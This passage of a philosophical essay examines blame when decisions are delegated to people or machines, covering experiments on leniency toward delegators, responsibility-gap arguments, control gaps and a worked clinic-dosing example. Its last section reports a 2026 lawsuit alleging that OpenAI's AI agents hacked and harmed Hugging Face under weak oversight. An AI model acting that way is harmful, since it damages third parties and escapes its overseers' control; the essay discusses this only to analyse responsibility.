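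How researchers ask about blame can also affect the answer. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), mock jurors divide 100 per cent of the fault among an AI system, the company that deployed it, its user and the victim, then divide it again among only the other three. One juror moved all of the AI's 15 per cent to the company. This is a sensible way to study compensation, but it doesn't let jurors say that both the company and the user were fully to blame.

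### A moral difference, an inference or a bias

People might be lenient to delegators because they think it is less bad to cause harm through someone else. The best evidence for this would be if people judged the indirect agent less harshly even when they knew both agents had the same knowledge, intentions, control and chance of causing harm, and still endorsed that difference after comparing the two. Coffman's results for players who took all $10 come closest. But people did not treat indirectness consistently across the versions of the experiment, and nobody asked the punishers whether they thought the difference was justified once they had noticed it.

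Alternatively, people may assume that delegators knew less or had less control. If so, telling people otherwise should remove the leniency. The leniency did disappear when Paharia and colleagues had people compare the drug companies, and the reports of unethical instructions also fit this explanation. The assumption is often reasonable, since a company that sells a drug may not know what the buyer will charge. It is also compatible with the claim that directness by itself makes no difference to blame, because the company's ignorance is what excuses it.

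This cannot explain why people who read a single version were still lenient to a company that had arranged the price rise by contract. Paharia and colleagues call that leniency a bias. Their explanation would be supported if the leniency depended on something that should not affect blame, such as the order of the questions. In another of their experiments, people read that a company had sold a drug knowing that the price would rise, and that it might have done so to avoid bad publicity. Those who considered this motive before rating how unethical the company was gave it 5.42, and those who considered it afterwards gave it 4.40. A company that raised the price itself got 6.36. Both groups thought the motive about equally likely to have influenced the company, so the difference was not just due to the first group having a lower opinion of its motives. But mentioning a discreditable motive might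 make any company look worse, and Paharia and colleagues did not test this with the company that raised the price itself.

The leniency probably comes partly from differences in risk and partly from reasonable guesses about what delegators knew. The drug company results suggest that bias also contributes, and Coffman's results are consistent with a sincere belief that acting through others is less bad.

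Even if we knew exactly how much each of these contributed, the way people assign blame in practice would not settle whether the blame is deserved. If nine people in ten would punish Agnes less for using a timer, poisoners have a reason to use timers, but it does not follow that those who do are less to blame. Feier and colleagues similarly say that their own results are not necessarily of moral significance by themselves. In the Zurich game, receivers took 1.31 points from an A who delegated to an unfair B, but only 0.24 from one who delegated to a fair B, although both As had done the same thing. Khoury would say that the two As are equally to blame, Hartman could say that the first is more to blame, and we cannot tell from the punishments which of them is right.

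This also applies to judgements that favour the argument against direct responsibility. Agnes's three poisonings appeared side by side, and Paharia and colleagues used the same method to get people to stop treating the companies differently. Paharia and colleagues accept that comparing cases can make us overlook things we would notice in each case alone. So someone could say that the comparison hides a real moral difference between pouring poison and setting a timer, but they would have to say what the difference is. When one company pays another to sell a drug at $9, it knows the price, agrees to it and profits from it. Having the other company's name on the packet hardly seems a reason for patients to blame the first company less.

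## Assigning blame when a decision is handed to a machine

In the Zurich game, receivers punished players less for delegating an unfair split, but they mostly punished the delegates instead. If the delegate is a machine, there may be nobody else to blame. Philosophers usually treat machines as *minimal agents*, which can form something like beliefs and intentions and act on them, but cannot respond to moral reasons and so cannot deserve blame. Christian List disagrees, and thinks some AI systems could be responsible much as companies can. If the person who handed over the decision isn't to blame for a harm either, the result is what philosophers call a responsibility gap, where blame seems fitting but no one can rightly be blamed.

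### From no direct control to no responsibility

Andreas Matthias introduced the idea of a responsibility gap in 2004. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) explains that Matthias was thinking about machines that learn. If an ordinary machine goes wrong, we trace the error back to its designers or owners, because they decide how it operates. But a machine that learns from experience may do things nobody programmed it to do. Matthias concluded that "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to be responsible for them. We therefore have to either give up such machines or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of the harm they do.

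In 2007 Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons. Himmelreich (2019) reports in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* that Sparrow objected to holding soldiers responsible for "machines whose decisions they did not control". Sparrow also thought a war can be just only if someone is responsible for the killing, so he concluded that armies should not use these weapons.

The argument goes roughly like this:

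1. No person controls what an autonomous machine decides.
2. People are responsible only for what they control.
3. So no person is responsible for the harm that results from the machine's decision.
4. The machine is not responsible either.
5. But somebody ought to be.

The argument that nobody is responsible for a machine's decision because nobody controls it is tempting if we don't notice that "control" changes meaning. If "control" means direct control, no person controls the machine's decision, but the principle that people are responsible only for what they control is false. Otherwise Sam would not be responsible for shooting the mayor, whose death he controlled only through a gun. If "control" includes indirect control, the principle is plausible, but we can't infer that nobody had control just because the machine made the decision. Someone may have chosen the machine, set its task,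 or kept the power to stop it.

Matthias can answer that learning machines take away people's indirect control as well, since nobody can predict what the machines will do. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* (2025) restates his argument as the claim that programmers cannot be to blame if they cannot foresee all the possible consequences. Nyholm, in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2017), describes another worry, that we cannot expect people to watch an automated system closely enough to control it. These are better reasons for excusing people than the fact that the machine made the decision. But they concern knowledge and the power to intervene, which people can also lack when they act with their own hands.

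They also don't apply to every learning machine. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) quotes one of Matthias's own examples, a system that learns to recognize lung cancer cells under a microscope. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but did much less to keep it from diagnosing cancer in healthy people, which can cause them great expense and distress. Nobody could have foreseen which healthy patients would get a false diagnosis, but the designers could foresee that some would, because they had decided which kind of mistake mattered more. That may have been a good decision. If it was a bad one, they could hardly defend it by saying that they didn't know which patients would be misdiagnosed.

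### A commander's control over risk

Himmelreich replies to the argument with the case of a commander who orders an autonomous drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. The drone comes across enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender, mistakes them for legitimate targets and bombs them.

On Himmelreich's definition, a person controls whether something happens if she can give an order such that it would happen in all relevantly similar situations if she gave the order, and in none of them if she didn't. In this sense, the commander does not control whether these particular soldiers are bombed, because the drone might have recognized their surrender if the light had been a little better. But she does control whether people in the region face a *risk* of a mistaken bombing, because they face it if she sends the drone and not otherwise. Himmelreich argues that this is enough control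 to make her responsible if she meets the other conditions for responsibility.

He compares the drone to a soldier under her command. The United States Army holds commanders responsible for everything their command does or fails to do, even though commanders don't aim every rifle. Nyholm makes a similar comparison with people who supervise and direct others.

Himmelreich's reply applies only to commanders who had a real choice about whether to use the drone, and it leaves the knowledge condition aside. He shows that commanders cannot always excuse themselves by citing a lack of control. They may still have the excuse that the drone had proved reliable in every sensible test.

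Controlling only the risk of the deaths does not make the commander responsible only for that risk, so it does not leave a gap in responsibility for the deaths themselves. Agnes had no better control over Walter's death, because her poison had a nine in ten chance of working and there were similar situations in which he would have lived. Yet nobody would say that she was to blame only for putting him at risk. Himmelreich's definition gives a sufficient condition for control, not a necessary one, so failing to meet it does not excuse either Agnes or the commander. The commander will usually be much less to blame, however, because she did not want anyone to die in this way.

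### Can there be a responsibility gap?

Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp go further and deny that there are any responsibility gaps. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, argue that when a machine causes harm, either nobody deserves blame or the blame belongs to people such as its designers, manufacturers or regulators. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, extend the argument to organizations. They define a responsibility gap as a case that meets two conditions:

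1. An artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting.
2. No human being can be blamed for it.

They argue that the two conditions for a gap, that blame is fitting and that it is impossible to blame anyone, contradict each other. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone. But there can be a reason to do something only if it is possible. So if blame is fitting, it must be possible to blame someone, and there is no gap.

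This refutes the idea of a gap only as they define it. Da Silva defines a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility our theories let us assign and how much we strongly feel somebody should bear. This definition is coherent, because people can feel strongly that someone must be to blame and be wrong. Da Silva excludes natural disasters because nobody thinks our theories are defective when a man whose house blows down in a storm looks for someone to blame and can't find anyone.

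Da Silva's definition also covers cases in which some people are to blame, but seemingly not enough. In 1987 a ferry sank in the English Channel and nearly two hundred people drowned. The official inquiry found that the company had been extremely sloppy, but the courts found no individual seriously enough at fault to receive a penalty that seemed to match the disaster. Harm does not come with a fixed amount of blame, though this mismatch is troubling if we expect a certain amount for each death. If several people were each a little careless and two hundred people died, the blame may be small and the harm enormous, as when a driver glances at the radio and kills a cyclist. There may also be a case for blaming the company itself, since Philip Pettit and others defend the view that companies can be blamed.

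Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think that people see gaps where there are none because they overlook one of two points. The first, the *no-blame point*, is that something can be bad, or even wrong, without anybody being to blame. A careful driver may have an accident because the sun is in her eyes. Similarly, a well-made driverless car may hit someone who steps out from behind a van. If no sensible precaution would have prevented the accident, the right amount of blame is none, so there is no gap when we blame nobody.

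People may resist this by imagining a human in the machine's place. Sparrow notes that if a person had done what an autonomous weapon did, we would immediately charge that person with a war crime. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call this comparison the anthropomorphic mistake. A machine that cannot respond to moral reasons is more like a small child. If a two-year-old set off a bomb, we would ask who left it within reach, but we wouldn't assume that somebody must bear the blame an adult would have deserved for setting it off.

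Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's other point, the *indirect-blame point*, is that someone may be to blame for a harm because of something they did earlier, even if nobody was in direct control when it occurred. They distinguish the operators of an artificial agent, who take part in its decisions and actions, from its *enablers*, who design, build, maintain or regulate it. A self-driving car has no operator, so nobody is directly responsible when it crashes. But if its engineers were negligent, they are indirectly to blame.

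### Whether indirect blame is a second kind of blame

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks need indirect blame to be as heavy as direct blame, though the term suggests something lighter. Pettit worried that gaps would create a loophole, letting people escape blame by arranging for an organization to do wrong. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks answer that anyone who did this, with an organization or a machine, would be indirectly to blame, so there is no loophole. But if indirect blame were lighter, people could still escape some blame by using a machine, as Agnes could by buying a timer.

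The enablers' blame also doesn't depend on anyone else having an excuse. In one of Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's examples, a factory's safety officers and managers fail to put in crucial safety measures, a machine breaks down, and a worker gets hurt. The machine's operators have an excuse because the safety measures were not their job, and Veluwenkamp and Hindriks trace the blame to the officers and managers. If one of the operators had also seen smoke coming out of the machine and said nothing, he would have no excuse, but the officers and managers would be no less to blame, because they would still have neglected their own job.

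Veluwenkamp and Hindriks use the drunk driver as their model, which may make this look more mysterious than it is. Dan had lost control of his body by the time he drove, but the engineers of a self-driving car were awake and sober when they skipped the tests, and they never lost control of their own bodies or minds. The crash is a consequence of what they did, like the accident with the runaway lorry, and there is no later action of theirs whose blame we have to trace to an earlier source.

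So indirect blame here is ordinary blame for earlier choices, together with whatever blame people bear for the results. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say much the same when they write that enablers are directly to blame for a machine's defect and indirectly to blame for the harm it causes. This tells us which fault explains the other. It does not tell us whether the harm makes the engineers any more blameworthy, which is the dispute between Hartman and Khoury again. (Demirtas would deny that they are to blame for the crash at all.)

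### Control gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think the real problem is a *control gap*, which exists when an agent has less control than it morally ought to have or imitate. People can have one too. Dan had a control gap when he got into his car, because alcohol had impaired his ability to recognize reasons and react to them in time. A machine cannot respond to moral reasons at all, but its makers can try to make it behave as if it did.

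How much control is enough depends on risk. On this account, an agent has a control gap exactly if it exposes others to a morally unacceptable risk, and the acceptable level may be lower for a machine than for a person. We might forgive a tired driver for reacting slowly, because tiredness is part of being human, but not a manufacturer for building a car that reacts just as slowly. A machine that causes fewer accidents than people do may therefore still have a control gap.

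A control gap can exist before it causes any harm, so people can look for it and fix it. They can try to make the machine a moral agent, or let its operators understand and influence what it does. They can also reduce how much control the machine needs by adding safety barriers or limiting where it may operate, for example by keeping drones away from built-up areas. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say that an artificial agent's enablers have a duty to close its control gaps.

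Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also say that if a machine has a control gap, its enablers must have failed in this duty. That doesn't seem to follow. Suppose a car's sensors fail in a rare kind of freezing fog, and no reasonable test would have revealed this. After the first accident, everyone can see that the cars are too dangerous to drive in that fog and that somebody ought to fix them, but this doesn't show that anyone was at fault earlier. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks could reply that the risk was acceptable until someone could have known about it, since they think blameless accidents always fall within the acceptable range. But then we would have to know whether anyone was to blame before we could say whether there was a control gap, so the idea could no longer help us work out who is to blame. It is more useful to allow that a control gap can exist without being anyone's fault, and that people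 are to blame for it if they should have found it, or if they find it and don't fix it.

Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, has since proposed replacing the idea of a responsibility gap with two others. One is a control misalignment, in which the wrong amount of control is in the wrong place. The other is an *epistemic* responsibility gap, in which it is hard to identify who is to blame. The second describes a common problem well. If sixty people worked on a system and nobody recorded who approved what, we may never find out whose carelessness led to an injury. But we still blame a hit-and-run driver when the police cannot find the car. Failing to keep records may also be a fault in itself, especially if people did it to hide who was to blame.

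Oimann and Tollon (2025) conclude in *Responsibility gaps and technology* that the problem lies in how we think about responsibility, not in advanced technology. Their conclusion fits the argument from control, which would excuse someone who hires a gunman or sets a timer as readily as someone who uses a learning machine. Technology can still make the practical problem much worse, because a learning system may be harder to understand than a timer and may act in far more cases.

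### Who owes an answer

Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that when AI causes harm, there is an abundance of responsibility rather than too little. This seems to contradict Matthias, but Kiener is talking about answerability, not blame. On his account, people are morally answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm, even if they were not at fault.

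Kiener's main example comes from Bernard Williams. A lorry driver runs over and kills a child through no fault of his own. It would be appalling if he shrugged and said that the death had nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks the child's parents are entitled to an answer. The driver should acknowledge his part, explain what happened and assure them that he was taking care. If everybody already knows that he was not at fault, a short answer may be enough.

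Kiener then replaces the driver with an AI system. Software engineers wrote the code for the lorry, testers looked for weaknesses, compliance officers checked that it met the rules, and designers decided which warnings a user would see. Many of these people may have helped cause an accident that they had some obligation to guard against, so they may owe the parents an answer.

This is stronger than the obligation to explain oneself that van de Poel and Sand describe, which rests on a reasonable suspicion that the person was in control. The lorry driver still owes an answer after that suspicion has gone. But Kiener's view allows that nobody is to blame, since he says people who owe an answer can avoid blame by showing they took proper care. A family could therefore question ten people and find that none of them is to blame. Matthias would be wrong to say that nobody was responsible in any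 sense, but Kiener has not shown that anyone deserves blame.

Danaher thinks we should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. He starts from choices that are tragic because two obligations conflict and neither cancels the other. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, some doctors had too few ventilators and had to decide which patients would get one. A doctor in that position can persuade herself that there was a clearly right answer, pass the choice to someone else, or make it and live with the distress. According to Danaher, each option has drawbacks, and passing the choice to a machine may have fewer than passing it to another person, who would also have to live with the choice. He says this is true only sometimes, and that some systems would make things worse.

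This is a humane reason for delegating, but delegating doesn't remove much blame. If the doctor's choice was justified, she was not to blame for it, however terrible she felt. The machine spares her that feeling, and perhaps the moral stain that Danaher thinks such choices leave. Someone still has to decide whether the machine should favour younger patients, sicker patients or those who arrived first. The hospital makes that choice once, in a meeting, and if the rule is indefensible, the people who adopted it are to blame.

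In a newer proposal, *Closing the Responsibility Gap*, Gong (2025) recommends that when no one seems responsible, responsibility should go mainly to people who voluntarily and intentionally did something earlier that caused the loss of control, and who expected to benefit personally from doing it. Gong thinks every apparent responsibility gap involves at least one such person.

The proposal's two conditions are not enough for blame. The man who drank the spiked iced tea chose to drink it, expected to enjoy it and lost control as a result. He seems to meet both conditions, but he is blameless because he could not have known about the alcohol. The condition about benefits may also be irrelevant. If two people release the same dangerous machine with the same knowledge, one for money and one as an unpaid favour, the volunteer's motive may be better, but she took the same risk with other people's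 lives. The proposal is much more plausible as a rule about compensation. It often seems fair that people who expect to profit from a risky activity should pay for the damage it does, even if they are not to blame.

### What a delegator still owes

Robert Goodin's account of "seeing to it" explains what people remain responsible for after they hand over a task. Like the bus company director that van de Poel and Sand describe, the person who delegated still has to establish that the process works, check it and correct it. She can also choose any process that works.

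A good result doesn't prove that the person responsible did her part. Goodin writes, "It is not enough that X occurs." A bus company director who never has the brakes inspected has not seen to her passengers' safety, even if they all get home. The duties Goodin describes concern the future, but they also help us assign blame afterwards, because we can use them to work out which failures to look for.

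Showing that a process works requires evidence about the task it will actually do. A machine that read scans well in one hospital may do badly in another where the equipment is older. How often to check depends on how serious a failure would be and how quickly things can change. If a system keeps learning, or its supplier keeps updating it, last year's test results may be little evidence of how it performs now.

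The political leader whose drones had no off switch had given up the power to correct the process, and so has a manager who signs a five-year contract with no way out. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks connect their idea of a duty to close control gaps with Goodin's related idea that people who have an obligation should make sure they can fulfil it.

Restoring direct control does not always put the blame in the right place. Suppose a hospital requires a junior pharmacist to approve every dose that a machine recommends, but gives him ten seconds for each and doesn't let him see the patient's records. Everyone will look at him first if a patient dies, because he approved the dose, but he has almost no chance of catching a mistake. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* sets out Danaher's earlier argument that people want to punish somebody when a machine does harm, and that this can lead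 them to pick a scapegoat. The pharmacist would be a convenient scapegoat, but the people who designed his job would be more to blame.

### A thousand cases a year

Nadia runs a clinic that sets one dose of a blood-thinning drug for each of 1,000 patients a year. A wrong dose can cause a serious bleed. When her staff set the doses by hand, about 20 patients (2 per cent) are harmed each year. Two automated systems are on sale. The accurate one would harm about 10 patients a year (1 per cent) and the cheap one about 40 (4 per cent). The cheap system's manufacturer publishes the 4 per cent figure.

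Suppose Nadia studies the evidence, buys the accurate system and checks its results every month, and about ten patients are still harmed. Giving up direct control of the doses doesn't make her to blame for these injuries, and there may be nobody else to blame either. Halving the injuries is not a complete defence, though. If a nurse could catch half of the remaining errors in five minutes a day, Nadia would need a good reason not to ask a nurse to do so.

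Nadia also needs to check whether the system does worse for some patients than its average suggests. Suppose 100 of the patients have kidney disease, and the accurate system harms 5 per cent of them, which accounts for five of the ten injuries. If the staff would harm only 2 per cent of these patients by setting their doses by hand, she could reduce the total from ten to seven by having them do so and using the system for everyone else. She would not be to blame for missing this in the first week, but she might be if the pattern had been in her monthly figures for years.

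Now suppose she buys the cheap system to save money, knowing its error rate. About 40 patients are harmed, which is 20 more than by hand and 30 more than with the accurate system. She is plainly to blame for choosing it. Owen runs a similar clinic where the staff set every dose by hand. To save the same amount, he makes them work so fast that, as he knows, 4 per cent of cases end in harm. We can even suppose that he sets every dose himself, with no intermediary. It is hard to see why either should be more to blame than the other, since they had the same knowledge and motive and exposed the same number of patients to the same risk.

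If the machine's mistakes are unrelated to the ones the staff would have made, only about 2 per cent of the patients it harms would have been harmed by the staff's decisions. So nearly all of the ten people harmed by the accurate system would have been fine if Nadia hadn't delegated, and so would nearly all of the forty harmed by the cheap one. Since this is true of both systems, it can't be what makes her to blame with the cheap one. The people harmed by either system can fairly ask her for an explanation. With the accurate system, she can say that she halved the average risk and could not tell in advance who would be harmed, but with the cheap one she can say only that she saved money.

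Her knowledge matters as much as her choice. If the manufacturer had hidden the cheap system's true error rate, and every independent test had put it at 1 per cent, Nadia would not be to blame for buying it. But if the true figure had been on the first page of a brochure she never opened, her ignorance would be no better an excuse than Tom's ignorance about the walnut oil.

Even if Nadia was blameless when she bought the system, she still has to check it. In the first three months it handles about 250 cases and harms about ten patients. At the advertised rate of 1 per cent, she would expect two or three injuries, and the chance of ten or more would be about one in 4,000, so anyone who looked at the figures would suspect that something was wrong. If she goes back to setting doses by hand, about 15 of the remaining 750 patients will be harmed. If she never looks and keeps the system, about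 30 will be. In that case she is to blame for failing to look, though not for the first ten injuries. Anyone who thinks that people can be to blame for consequences should also blame her for later injuries.

Finally, suppose that Nadia buys the accurate system because she likes the colour of the box, without asking about error rates. About ten patients are harmed. She has not seen to her patients' safety, and we could reasonably criticize how she chose. But she doesn't seem to be to blame for the ten injuries, because choosing carefully would have led her to the same machine. Tom was in the same position when the label he failed to read had a misprint. If the cheap system had come in the attractive box, she would not have this defence.

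None of this settles who should pay. The law might require the clinic to compensate all ten patients harmed by the accurate system, even though nobody was to blame. As Kiener explains, strict liability does not depend on fault, so it can apply even to someone who took proper care. The law might also not hold Nadia liable if she chose the right machine for a silly reason, since her carelessness did no damage.

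### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over an incident in July in which its AI agents harmed another company, Hugging Face. According to the Associated Press in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), the suit alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards, and that this is a public nuisance under state law. Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them. Wells (2026), in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, reports that the suit also alleges the harm was foreseeable, given how OpenAI had chosen to test its models and how poorly it oversaw them. Bonta rejected the idea that "we can pass off the blame to machines". OpenAI replied that the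 suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards since July. The allegations concern what the company chose, what it knew and how well it checked, which are also the things that would make Nadia to blame. They do not depend on anyone at OpenAI having directly controlled what the agents did. If they are true, the people who made those decisions may be morally to blame for the harm. They may not be if the company instead took every reasonable precaution against dangers it could foresee. OpenAI's point about other labs does little to excuse it, because a danger that the whole industry has identified is easier to foresee. But the court has to decide whether OpenAI broke California's laws and what it must do about it, and could rule against the company without deciding how much moral blame any of its employees deserve.
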